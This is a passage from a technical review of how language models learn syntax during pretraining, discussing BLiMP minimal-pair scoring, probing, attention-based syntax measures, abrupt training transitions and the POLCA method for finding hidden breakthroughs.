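For masked models, researchers hide one word at a time, as Liu and colleagues did with RoBERTa, but usually add up the log probabilities instead of averaging them. The sum is called a pseudo-log-likelihood. In "These dogs barks", the mismatch lowers the terms for both "dogs" and "barks", because the model predicts each word from all the others. In an autoregressive model, the mismatch lowers only the term for "barks". Graichen and colleagues found that masked models tend to beat autoregressive ones on average BLiMP scores, and part of this advantage may come from the scoring.

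The test compares the model's scores for two sentences, so accuracy can fall far below the 50% expected from random guessing if the model consistently scores the ungrammatical sentence higher.

The preference also reflects things other than grammar, above all word frequency. One BLiMP paradigm has pairs such as "The students perform" and "The student perform", which differ in the noun. Suppose an autoregressive model gives these probabilities at two checkpoints, leaving out the shared first word and the full stop:

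| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| "students" after "The" | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| "student" after "The" | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| "perform" after "The students" | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| "perform" after "The student" | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Score of "The students perform" | 0.12 per million | 0.24 per million |
| Score of "The student perform" | 0.20 per million | 0.10 per million |

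The earlier checkpoint already makes "perform" more likely after the plural noun than after the singular, but it fails the pair because "student" is more common than the plural. The model passes only once the effect of agreement outweighs this difference in frequency. Accuracy on the paradigm can therefore start to rise well after the model has begun to learn agreement.

When the two sentences have different numbers of tokens, summing and averaging their log probabilities can favour different sentences. Suppose one sentence has five tokens whose log probabilities sum to −20, and the other has the same five plus an easily predicted sixth token at −1. The sum favours the shorter sentence (−20 against −21), while the average favours the longer one (−3.5 against −4).

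### A shared order of learning

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, asked whether different models learn BLiMP's paradigms in a similar order. They trained four small GPT-2 models with different seeds, a larger GPT-2 and versions of TransformerXL, another autoregressive transformer, mostly on about 3 billion words of Wikipedia and books. They measured each checkpoint's accuracy on each of the 67 paradigms and correlated these accuracies between models. A high correlation means that two models tend to be more accurate on the same paradigms.

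Results from the four seeds were already highly correlated after 10,000 steps, when the models still predicted words poorly. Models of different sizes learn at different speeds, so Choshen and colleagues compared the two sizes of GPT-2 at points where they predicted text equally well, and found a correlation above 0.9. The two sizes also tended to pass and fail the same individual pairs, with an agreement of 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the training text made more difference than changing the seed, but this effect shrank during training.

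Choshen and colleagues also compared the small GPT-2 at each step with fixed checkpoints of the larger one. The correlation peaked when the two had about the same average accuracy and fell once the small model became more accurate than the checkpoint. They conclude that the learning path is close to one-dimensional, so a model's average score largely predicts which paradigms it has learned.

Shared word frequencies could produce some of this similarity. A unigram model, which uses only the frequency of each word, classified seven paradigms perfectly and an eighth with 98.1% accuracy, and scored 0% on eight others. Any two models that learn word frequencies first will perform similarly on those paradigms. But the small GPT-2 was not most similar to a five-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, at the point where their average accuracies were equal. The similarity between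 the neural models therefore can't be explained only by some paradigms being easier than others.

Early in training, the small GPT-2 most resembled a version of itself that ignored word order. Later it became more like n-gram models, especially the bigram model, before that similarity declined too. Syntactic tree depth predicted the model's difficulties worse than sentence length at first and better by the end, though neither predicted them well. The model's correlation with human accuracy rose but stayed below 0.5.

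### Comparison with children

Children tend to acquire constructions in a fixed order. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) compared this order with the order in which language models learn constructions. They trained 48 GPT-2 models with different seeds on 181 megabytes of Wikipedia text and tested them every 100 steps on 96 sets of minimal pairs from BLiMP and two other benchmarks. All the models ended above chance on 64 of the sets. Evanson et al. ranked the sets by the number of steps each model needed to reach 90% of its final accuracy, and these rankings had an average correlation of 0.743 between models.

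This criterion has a problem similar to that of the 97% mark in the RoBERTa study. If a model's final accuracy on a set is 55%, the threshold is 49.5%, which the model can reach by guessing at the start of training. Sets that the models barely learn can therefore count as learned early.

Learning was parallel rather than sequential. Evanson and colleagues divided the sets of tests into early, middle and late groups, and in every group 95% of the tests improved within the first 300 steps, though the late group improved more slowly.

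The children's data for the comparison come from a study of 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 to 71 months, which recorded whether each child produced certain constructions in spontaneous speech.

| Stage | What the children produced | What the models were tested on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | simple sentences with subject and verb | subject-verb agreement in simple sentences |
| 2 | questions with words like "what" | subject-verb agreement in questions |
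| 3 | relative clauses | subject-verb agreement across a relative clause |

Forty-six of the 48 models learned the three constructions in the same order as children. Evanson and colleagues calculate a probability of about $10^{-36}$ that this would happen by chance, treating each model as an independent draw from the six possible orders. But the models share an architecture and a corpus, so their consistency shows that the order is stable across seeds. If that order were unrelated to the children's, the two would still match one time in six. The child and model studies also measure different things, since a child who produces relative clauses may not have mastered agreement across them.

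Evanson and colleagues also checked whether the models needed syntax to pass the tests. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", the nearest noun, "lady", is singular like the subject, so a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets the right answer. In incongruent sentences, the nearest noun differs in number from the subject, so this shortcut fails. On these sentences, the models never rose above chance at stage 3 and barely reached it at stage 2, while GPT-2 large, trained on far more text, scored above 75%. The models' apparent progress at the later stages therefore came mostly from shortcuts. The models also began with a bias towards plural verbs, so accuracy on plurals rose sharply and then fell, while accuracy on singulars fell and then rose.

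In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) analyse sentences with a misleading nearby noun separately for each condition. They find distinct phases of training in which the model's behaviour matches particular heuristics. A single accuracy curve for all conditions would hide these phases.

### Curves that fall

Choshen and colleagues grouped the 67 curves by shape. Some rose, some stayed near chance, some reached a perfect score almost at once, and some sank towards zero. They inspected a few paradigms whose curves started high and then fell, and found that simple rules solve some of them. In one, always preferring pronouns like "he" to ones like "himself" gives a perfect score. A model that begins with such a rule does well until it learns more about the words involved. Its score on one paradigm can therefore fall while its English improves overall.

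In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) found a similar variety of curves across Pythia checkpoints, including some that fall. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) followed 15 Pythia-style models, trained on 3 billion tokens, through 705 checkpoints. For most phenomena, accuracy barely improved over the first 100 million tokens and then rose sharply, and many curves were U-shaped. In one case, accuracy fell because the models learned to prefer "any" in the noun phrase before they had a preference in the verb phrase.

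Training on more text does not always raise a model's accuracy on a paradigm it fails. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text and found that it scored below chance on nine paradigms. They then replaced 1% of the training text with synthetic documents containing the construction that a paradigm tests, about 3,000 relevant sentences in all. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the nine.

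| Construction | GPT-2, 100 million tokens | GPT-2, 10 billion tokens | Llama-3 70B, over 15 trillion tokens | GPT-2, 100 million tokens with targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ever" in the scope of "only" | 20.9 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 69.4 |
| Reflexive pronoun at the front of the sentence | 37.2 | 36.2 | 49.6 | 78.9 |
| Quantifiers after "there is" | 23.4 | 23.2 | 57.6 | 51.8 |
| Questions out of a clause used as subject | 40.4 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 52.2 |

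Eight of the nine improved with synthetic example sentences, but random synthetic text did not have the same effect. For the fronted reflexives, about 30 example sentences were enough to reach 72.3%. Renduchintala and Bhatia infer that the model lacked examples rather than the capacity to learn. But the synthetic sentences use the same syntactic templates as the test, so the model may have learned the templates rather than the wider rule. Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2 curve for the fronted reflexives rose and then fell as training text increased, so a model can also lose a correct preference without extra examples to sustain it.

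### Learning and forgetting single words

Each sentence score is a sum over words, so curves for single words can help explain why pair scores change. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five 124-million-parameter models with different seeds, saved 222 checkpoints of each, and tracked the surprisal of each of one million words in held-out text. Surprisal, $-\log_2 p(w)$, is lower when the model predicts the word better.

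They summarised each curve in several numbers:

- Age of acquisition is the logarithm of the step at which surprisal has fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its minimum.
- Forgettability is the total amount by which the smoothed curve rises again during training.
- Variability is the standard deviation of surprisal over the last quarter of training.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a surprisal of 15.6 bits. A word whose minimum surprisal is 2 bits counts as "acquired" at 8.8 bits, halfway between the two. A model that knows only word frequencies gets below 8.8 bits on any word that makes up at least one in 400 tokens of text, so for common words the acquisition date may be a poor measure of grammatical learning.

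The models' predictions most resembled a unigram model's at around step 1,000, then a bigram model's, and so on up to a 5-gram model's. The total loss fell smoothly, but the curves for individual words often rose and fell suddenly. These curves were consistent across seeds: a word's curve in one run was typically closer to the same word's curve in another run than 99.93% of other words' curves were. Frequent words were learned earlier, varied less and were forgotten less often. Age of acquisition and forgettability were only weakly correlated (0.14), so a model may still forget a word it learned early.

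Chang and colleagues did not test grammatical pairs, but their results suggest why results on such pairs fluctuate between checkpoints. A pair's margin is the difference between the total log-probabilities the model assigns to its two sentences. It shrinks if the model forgets the grammatical sentence or gets better at predicting the ungrammatical one. If the margin is already small, a slight change in either log-probability can turn a pass into a fail.

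Knowledge of words affects the scores in another way. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) compared models' BLiMP scores with their ability to distinguish real words from invented ones. In models that split text into word pieces, the two were highly correlated for more than half of BLiMP's phenomena. The correlation was much weaker in models that read single characters, so it depends partly on how a model divides its text.

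### Pairs the model has partly seen before

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn grammar first on phrases they have seen. The researchers trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, on about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. From each test pair they extracted the phrases that contain the contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They counted a pair as exposed if either phrase occurred word for word in the training text, and took the first checkpoint with 80% accuracy as the point of learning.

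Only five of the 67 paradigms met the conditions for the main analysis, partly because accuracy on many others rose too early or never reached 80%. On these five, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% on exposed pairs before unexposed pairs, and the second column of the table gives the delay over three seeds (two for the third row). The last column is for a simple probe that separates new sentences along the average difference between the final-layer vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences at the last word.

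| Paradigm | Delay in steps | How well the direction separates the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | 100–500 | improves clearly |
| Subject-verb agreement, verb differs | 300–500 | improves clearly |
| Subject-verb agreement, noun differs | 300–900 | stays close to chance |
| Irregular participles ("went" or "gone") | 500–600 | well above chance from early on |
| "There is soon to be" or "There is willing to be" | 400–500 | improves clearly |

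Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the delay, but they do not control for word frequency. Phrases that occur in 200 million tokens probably contain more common words than phrases that are absent, so the delay may reflect familiar words as well as familiar phrases.

In the third row, the two measures disagree at the same checkpoints. The model learned to prefer the grammatical sentences, but the probe could not distinguish them from the ungrammatical ones. This may be because the probe used the final layer's vector at the last word, which mainly serves to predict what comes next. In these pairs, the agreement matters earlier, when the model predicts "perform" from "students" or "student". A probe on the noun's vector might have given a different result.

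### Probe scores and minimal pairs across models

Neither probe scores nor grammaticality test scores consistently improve faster during pretraining. In RoBERTa, the linear probes reached their 97% mark at 20% of training and BLiMP at 36%, although scores on some kinds of agreement rose at least as fast as the probe scores. In Pythia, all ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model had learned subject-verb agreement by step 2,000, while average probe scores kept rising until about step 10,000.

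*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with better syntactic probe scores also do better on BLiMP. It compared 32 finished models of up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. We would learn little from correlating the two scores within one training run, since both rise early and then flatten.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on about 40,000 sentences of the Penn Treebank, after subtracting each word's context-free embedding from its representation to reduce the influence of word meaning. The first is Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The second, the orthogonal probe, is a variant that rotates the representation and then rescales each direction. The third, the head-word probe, chooses each word's head, so its score also depends on the direction of the arcs. They picked the best layer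 on the treebank, reusing the structural probe's layer for the orthogonal probe, and then applied each probe to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP.

A better model might do well on both measures because its representations are better in general. The study checks for this with a control probe that predicts how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in the GloVe vectors, which ignore context. This task requires knowledge of words but not of syntax.

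They then fitted a line, $y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \varepsilon$, with one data point per model, where $y$ is the model's BLiMP accuracy and $x$ is its probe score. The $R^2$ in the table is the share of the variation in accuracy between models that the line explains, adjusted so that a useless predictor gets a value near zero or slightly negative. The p-values for individual phenomena are corrected for multiple tests.

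| Probe | BLiMP pairs | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | all | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | all | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | all | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Structural | subject-verb agreement | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| Structural | filler-gap dependencies | −0.028 | 1.0 | −0.033 |
| Structural | anaphor agreement | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |
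| Orthogonal | anaphor agreement | 0.173 | 0.002 | 0.364 |
| Control | irregular forms | 0.287 | 0.009 | 0.299 |

None of the syntactic probes significantly predicts overall accuracy. Among the 13 phenomena, the only significant link is between two of the probes and anaphor agreement (matching words like "herself" to the noun they refer to). Agarwal and colleagues doubt even this result, because the control probe, which was not designed to detect syntax, predicts accuracy on irregular verb forms about as well.

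With 32 models, a weak relationship is hard to detect. The structural probe's p-value implies a standard error of about 0.08, so the data are compatible with slopes from roughly −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, a model whose probe recovers ten percentage points more of the arcs would score three points higher on BLiMP. Probe accuracy is therefore not a reliable guide to grammatical performance, though the two may be modestly related.

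Agarwal and colleagues also looked at single sentences, using two hard paradigms each for subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the relevant arc joins "prints" and "aggravate". If the model uses that arc to decide the pair, and the structural probe detects the structure the model uses, the probe and the model should tend to succeed on the same sentences. For three of the four paradigms, their outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models, which is about what two unrelated measures would produce. For example, if the probe found the arc in 70% of sentences and the model independently passed 60% of the pairs, they would match in 54% (both right in 42%, both wrong in 12%).

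Finally, they compared the probe's trees for sentences in pairs the model passed with its trees for those in pairs it failed. Only 8 of the 67 paradigms had significantly better trees for the passed pairs in at least five models.

### Why the two measures disagree

The probes and the minimal pairs may test different syntax. A treebank score averages over all arcs, most of them short and common, while a large share of BLiMP tests rare constructions such as island effects. This difference explains part of the RoBERTa result, where the model learned agreement no later than the probe tasks and island effects after them. It cannot explain the results on single arcs, because there the probe and the minimal pair test the same relation in the same sentence.

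Different starting levels and ceilings can also shift the apparent dates, as they can for factual tests. On the exponential curve used for that comparison, BLiMP accuracy that rises from 50% to 85% reaches 97% of its final value after $2.6\,\tau$, while a probe that rises from 85% to 97% does so after $1.4\,\tau$. The ratio is 1.8, which matches the ratio between the 36% and 20% that Liu and colleagues report. The probes' starting level of 85% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that the gap could arise without any difference in the speed of learning. Rescaling both curves as Zhang and colleagues did would show whether the speeds differ.

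A third possible explanation is that a probe trained on 40,000 parsed sentences may compensate for differences in representation quality, which would flatten its curve and shrink the differences between models. Liu and colleagues suspected this when changing the corpus affected their linguistic probe scores less than their BLiMP scores. A change of text type is a less likely cause, since Agarwal and colleagues found comparable probe scores on the treebank and on BLiMP's artificial sentences. Repeating a probe with fewer examples, or measuring its description length, at checkpoints with known BLiMP accuracy would show how much the probe's training data masks differences between representations.

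The remaining explanations concern what information the model uses to choose between the sentences. It may encode a dependency that a probe can read but choose on other grounds, such as word frequency or the nearest noun. It may also use the dependency in a form that a linear probe misses. Splitting pairs into congruent and incongruent cases can expose a shortcut, as it did for Evanson's models. But when a model passes the incongruent cases too and the probe still fails, or when the probe succeeds and the model fails, neither curve shows which information the model used. Agarwal and colleagues did not alter any representations, so their results cannot distinguish these explanations either.

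## Loss curves, attention patterns and abrupt change in masked language models

Researchers can also look for syntax in a transformer's attention weights, which doesn't require training a classifier. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tracked attention patterns, loss and BLiMP accuracy through the same BERT pretraining runs. All three changed abruptly, whereas most probe scores rise smoothly and then flatten. Chen and colleagues also altered the training to test whether the model's grammatical ability depends on the attention patterns.

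### Measuring syntax in attention

For each word, an attention head assigns weights that sum to 1 across the words in the text, and it draws most on the words with the largest weights. In a trained BERT, some heads concentrate on one grammatical relation. For example, one head may link objects to their verbs and another may link adjectives to nouns. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

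To measure it, they treat the largest attention weight as a guess at the dependency tree. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to word $j$ when it processes word $i$. The head's guess at the parent of word $i$, meaning the word that $i$ depends on, is

$$f_{h,l}(x_i) = \arg\max_{x_j}\ \max\big(\alpha_{ij}^{(h,l)},\ \alpha_{ji}^{(h,l)}\big)$$

The formula uses attention weights in both directions. In "The old chef bought fresh bread", suppose that a head gives "bought" a weight of 0.45 when it processes "bread", and gives "bread" a weight of 0.60 when it processes "fresh". The formula takes the larger weight, so it wrongly predicts that "fresh" is the parent of "bread". A head that specialises in objects might give "bought" a weight of 0.80 when it processes "bread", which would correctly make "bought" the parent.

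For each type of relation, Chen and colleagues keep the head that correctly identifies the most parents in 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. They then compute the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the share of all words whose parent these heads identify.

This measure is generous in two ways. The annotation supplies the relation, which determines which head to use, so the score measures how specialised the heads are, not how well they could be used to parse new text. Choosing the best of BERT's 144 heads for each relation also raises the score somewhat, even if no head has specialised. Both advantages apply at every checkpoint, so they are unlikely to cause a sudden rise.

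### Two breaks during one drop in the loss

Chen and colleagues pretrained BERT from three seeds on Wikipedia and BookCorpus. Each step processed 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. They planned a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000, because some runs became numerically unstable after that.

In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 (2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens). UAS rose sharply as this drop began, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy rose sharply later in the drop. Chen and colleagues call the start of the UAS rise the structure onset and the start of the BLiMP rise the capabilities onset.

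They date each onset with a formula that finds the sharpest upward bend in a curve $f$, comparing the change over the next $\Delta$ steps with the change over the previous $\Delta$:

$$\text{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t\ \big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

If UAS at five successive checkpoints were 20, 20, 21, 45 and 50, the formula would select the third checkpoint, because UAS rises 1 point just before it and 24 points just after it. The formula selects a point on any curve, even one that bends gently, so it can locate an abrupt change but can't show that one occurred. The evidence that the change was abrupt is the shape of the curves.

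Scores on most GLUE tasks after fine-tuning also jumped at the structure onset. Performance on a few BLiMP tasks fell at that point, though it later improved on most of them. The intrinsic dimension of the representations estimates how many independent directions they vary in. It dropped just before the structure onset, rose until the capabilities onset and then declined for the rest of the analysed training. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise as a short phase of memorisation.

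The five MultiBERTs runs with public checkpoints provide limited evidence for this. Their UAS had already plateaued by step 20,000, so they learned the structure somewhat earlier than Chen's models did.

### Penalising and rewarding the structure

When one break follows another within a few thousand steps, the second might depend on the first, but both could also result from a third change that caused the loss to fall. Comparing seeds did not help, because UAS was unrelated to loss or BLiMP accuracy among the 25 finished MultiBERTs models.

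Chen and colleagues therefore trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the standard loss for predicting masked words, and $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $i$ according to an automatic parser. $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in any head, plus the largest from $j$ to $i$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between a word and its syntactic neighbours, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. Because $\gamma$ takes the largest weight over all heads and layers, a model cannot avoid the penalty by moving the pattern to a different head.

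The table gives averages over three seeds. Lower loss is better, and the other two scores are in per cent.

| Training | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | GLUE, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 | GLUE, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74 | 74 | 1.55 | 75 | 74 |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74 | 59 | 2.17 | 77 | 63 |
| Structure penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67 | 69 | 1.76 | 62 | 73 |
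| Structure penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 | 74 | 1.55 | 76 | 75 |

The penalty prevented the spike in UAS, and BLiMP accuracy did not rise sharply either. By step 300,000, the penalised models had almost caught up on GLUE but were 13 points behind on BLiMP. The standard errors on those two BLiMP scores are about 5 points each, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When Chen and colleagues shifted the structure onset by lifting the penalty at different times, the capabilities onset still came after it, which makes it less likely that a separate factor caused both.

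The models rewarded for the structure only matched the ordinary models' BLiMP accuracy at step 100,000, and their loss was far worse. Their BLiMP accuracy began to rise before UAS had finished rising. Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure only has to reach some threshold for grammatical ability to follow. A threshold would also explain why UAS and BLiMP accuracy are unrelated among the 25 finished models, if all of them had passed it.

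Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. Their results support a weaker claim, since the penalised models still score well above the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers accept that models eventually learn other ways to handle some of the grammar.

It is also unclear whether the penalty removed syntax specifically. Most dependency arcs join words that are close together, so penalising attention to syntactic neighbours largely penalises attention to nearby words. The behaviour of the penalised models fits this reading, because their attention depended less on distance and they first improved at predicting hidden words from long stretches of context. Training a model with the same penalty on attention between nearby words that no arc connects would help to separate the two explanations.

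### Competition during training

The penalised models' loss also dropped abruptly, starting at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training. For a short time they predicted words better than the ordinary models did. Chen and colleagues infer that BERT can use another strategy, probably based on the general content of distant words, and that this strategy competes with syntactic attention.

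To exploit this, they applied the penalty only at the start of training. Applying it for the first 3,000 steps made the structure appear sooner and more strongly. At step 100,000, the loss was slightly but significantly lower than in ordinary training (1.75 against 1.77), while the gains on BLiMP and GLUE were not significant. At step 300,000, no significant advantage remained. By then, the representations of these models, compared using CKA, were about as similar to those of ordinary models as the ordinary models' were to each other, although their predictions still differed somewhat more.

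Longer penalties delayed and weakened the spike in UAS until it disappeared. Models did worst on every measure when Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty during the break at around step 6,000. Lifting it later also left the model without syntactic attention but did less damage overall. An ordinary checkpoint series could not have revealed these effects because it records only the path that training actually took.

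### Why other trajectories look smooth

Like Chen's BERT, the RoBERTa that Liu and colleagues reproduced is a masked model trained with 256 sequences per step and 10,000 warm-up steps. Yet RoBERTa's probe scores rise and then plateau without any obvious break. Several features of the measurements or plots could explain why no break is apparent.

After step 12,800, Liu and colleagues saved RoBERTa only every 20,000 steps. A change like BERT's, from step 20,000 to step 30,000, would fall entirely between two neighbouring checkpoints. The plot would join them with a straight line, so a reader could not tell a jump over 500 steps from a steady climb over 20,000. In a pilot, Liu and colleagues saw the loss begin to level off at around step 50,000, so much of the learning fell between very few checkpoints. Wide spacing therefore makes it impossible to rule out a break in RoBERTa. But wide spacing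 alone does not make a curve look smooth, because a single steep segment on an axis of a million steps tends to look sudden. It also cannot explain BERT's probe scores, which rose over several thousand steps even when Müller-Eberstein and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

Smoothing makes sudden jumps look more gradual. Liu and colleagues smoothed their curves using an exponential moving average with a coefficient of 0.5, so each plotted point is the average of the new score and the previous plotted point. If a score jumps from 50% to 90% at one checkpoint and stays there, the curve shows 70%, 80%, 85% and 87.5% at that checkpoint and the next three. With checkpoints 20,000 steps apart, the curve is still rising 60,000 steps after the jump. Their 97% marks come from the raw scores, so smoothing did not affect the timing of those marks.

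Averaging over tasks, like averaging over seeds, can hide breaks that happen at different times. Each of Liu's summary curves averages four or five tasks. Chen's BLiMP curve averages 67 tasks and still shows a break, because most of them improve at about the same time. In RoBERTa, the linguistic probing tasks also improve at about the same time as each other, so averaging them should not hide a shared break.

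The choice of step axis makes the largest difference. The table compares the steep part of BERT's probe scores in the MultiBERTs with the drop in loss that Chen and colleagues observed, giving the share of the plot's width each would occupy on two axes that end at step 2,000,000.

| Change | Steps | Linear axis from 0 | Logarithmic axis from step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep rise in probe scores | 1,000–10,000 | 0.45% | 19% |
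| Steep drop in the loss | 20,000–30,000 | 0.5% | 3% |

The rise in probe scores and the drop in loss take almost the same number of steps. Both look vertical on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis the rise in probe scores looks gradual while the drop in loss still looks sudden. Calling one abrupt and the other smooth may therefore mostly reflect the choice of axis. Neither axis is inherently correct, since a linear axis measures training in updates and a logarithmic one measures it in doublings.

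Chen and colleagues checked whether plotting against step count might distort the curves, for example if the optimiser suddenly started taking longer steps. They redrew the curves against the parameters' overall size, their distance from their initial values and the approximate length of the path they had travelled. The breaks appeared on all three axes, which rules out this artefact but doesn't settle how a break of 10,000 steps compares with a rise that began much earlier.

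A probe that already scores well on an untrained model has less room to improve. On an axis from 0 to 100%, a jump from 85% to 97% between two checkpoints covers 12% of the height, while a jump from 50% to 90% covers 40%, so the first looks less abrupt. But a high starting score reduces the height of the rise without changing its duration, so it cannot turn a jump into a gradual curve. Rescaling the scores so that the untrained model is at 0% and the best checkpoint is at 100% restores the full height and leaves the duration unchanged.

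Some metrics make gradual change look sudden. UAS counts a predicted head as right only if the correct word gets the most attention weight. If that weight grows steadily from 0.05 to 0.35 while the strongest rival stays at 0.20, the prediction switches from wrong to right as soon as the weight passes 0.20. Chen and colleagues therefore also plotted the attention weight on syntactic neighbours directly. For BLiMP, they replaced accuracy with a relative probability, $p/(p+\bar p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct sentence in a pair and $\bar p$ that of the incorrect one. Both measures still changed abruptly.

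The check on BLiMP is weaker than it looks, because this ratio is an S-shaped function of the difference between the two log probabilities. As that difference (in natural logarithms) rises steadily from −4 to 4, the ratio rises from 0.02 to 0.98, with nearly half the increase between −1 and 1. Plotting the difference would avoid the problem. The loss is better evidence of a sudden change, since it has no threshold and is already logarithmic.

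Once the plots are comparable, the remaining difference may come from what the methods measure. A linear probe can combine weak signals from hundreds of dimensions and learn from thousands of annotated examples, so it may find syntactic information well before any single head has specialised. The attention measure detects nothing until one head puts most of its weight on the right word. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that breaks of this kind may result from poor training settings and could vanish with better ones. RoBERTa's peak learning rate was five times theirs, and the MultiBERTs learned the structure sooner than their models and reached a slightly lower loss. A linear probe fitted to Chen's own checkpoints would show whether decodable syntactic information also changes abruptly in those runs.

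### What "early" means in updates

Most studies report that syntax appears early, and they usually give the date as a percentage of training.

| Model and measure | Criterion | Share of the planned run | Updates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, linguistic probes (Liu and colleagues) | 97% of the best score | 20% of 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 25 billion |
| MultiBERTs, part-of-speech probe (Müller-Eberstein and colleagues) | 90% of the final score | 0.5% of 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.13 to 1.3 billion |
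| Pythia, 410 million parameters, subject-verb agreement (Yao and colleagues) | above 88% accuracy in all ten runs | 1.4% of 143,000 | about 2,000 | 4 billion |
| BERT, steep drop in loss (Chen and colleagues) | span of the drop | 2–3% of 1,000,000 | 20,000 to 30,000 | 2.6 to 3.9 billion |

The percentage of training completed at a given update depends on how long the researchers chose to train. Ten thousand updates are 0.5% of a MultiBERTs run but 7% of a Pythia run, and would be 1% of the RoBERTa run. RoBERTa's linguistic probes seem to mature 40 times later than BERT's part-of-speech probe when measured in percentages, but 20 times later when measured in updates. Part of the gap between the two models comes from the stricter threshold. The token count for the MultiBERTs is a range because there is disagreement over how much text each step contained. Pythia needed the fewest updates but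 more text than the MultiBERTs, so the ranking also depends on the unit.

### Breaks under a smooth loss

Chen and colleagues could date a sudden change because they knew which skill to look for. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) look for sudden changes without choosing a skill in advance. They argue that most of these changes go unnoticed because the loss combines all examples, and all movements of the parameters, into one number. Many abrupt drops at different times add up to a smooth curve.

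Their method, POLCA, separates the loss in two ways. It follows the loss on each predicted token, and it divides every change in that loss among different directions in the space of parameters. For token $x$ and direction $b$, the share of the change between two checkpoints is approximately

$$\langle b,\ \nabla L(x; \theta_t)\rangle \cdot \langle b,\ \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\rangle$$

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along $b$, and the second is how far training moved the parameters along $b$. If the slope is −2 and the parameters move by 0.1, this direction lowers the loss by 0.2. If another direction raises it by 0.15 at the same moment, the token's loss falls by only 0.05, and an ordinary loss curve would barely register two sizeable changes.

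The directions come from the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. At regular checkpoints, Kangaslahti and colleagues add the directions of strongest curvature that are not already in their set, and later drop those along which the average loss did not decrease. For each remaining direction, they add up each token's loss changes over time and group the tokens whose cumulative curves have similar shapes.

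They first tested this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits require a carry from the previous column, and they wanted to see whether any group of tokens would isolate that skill. They also counted the groups whose loss curves bent most sharply after step 1,000, when the overall loss was already flat.

| How the tokens were grouped | Largest share of carries in any group | Groups with a break after step 1,000 |
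|---|---|---|
| By the loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| By changes in that loss | 52% | 0% |
| By an earlier method that assigns loss changes to single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| By POLCA | 97% | 36% |

POLCA has an advantage in the first column because it groups the tokens once per direction, which gives it many more chances to produce a pure group. This probably accounts for only part of the gap, since one of its first two directions already gave a group with 90% carries. The second column uses the same kind of formula as Chen's onsets. The formula locates the sharpest bend in any curve, even a slight one, but doesn't measure the bend's size.

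Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. They labelled each group by the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three tokens before it. For 22 of the 26 directions, one or two parts of speech were enough to describe at least one group. One group contained places where the model should predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. The group's loss along one direction dropped suddenly, while its ordinary loss stayed smooth. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename a preceding noun moved the opposite way from the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list.

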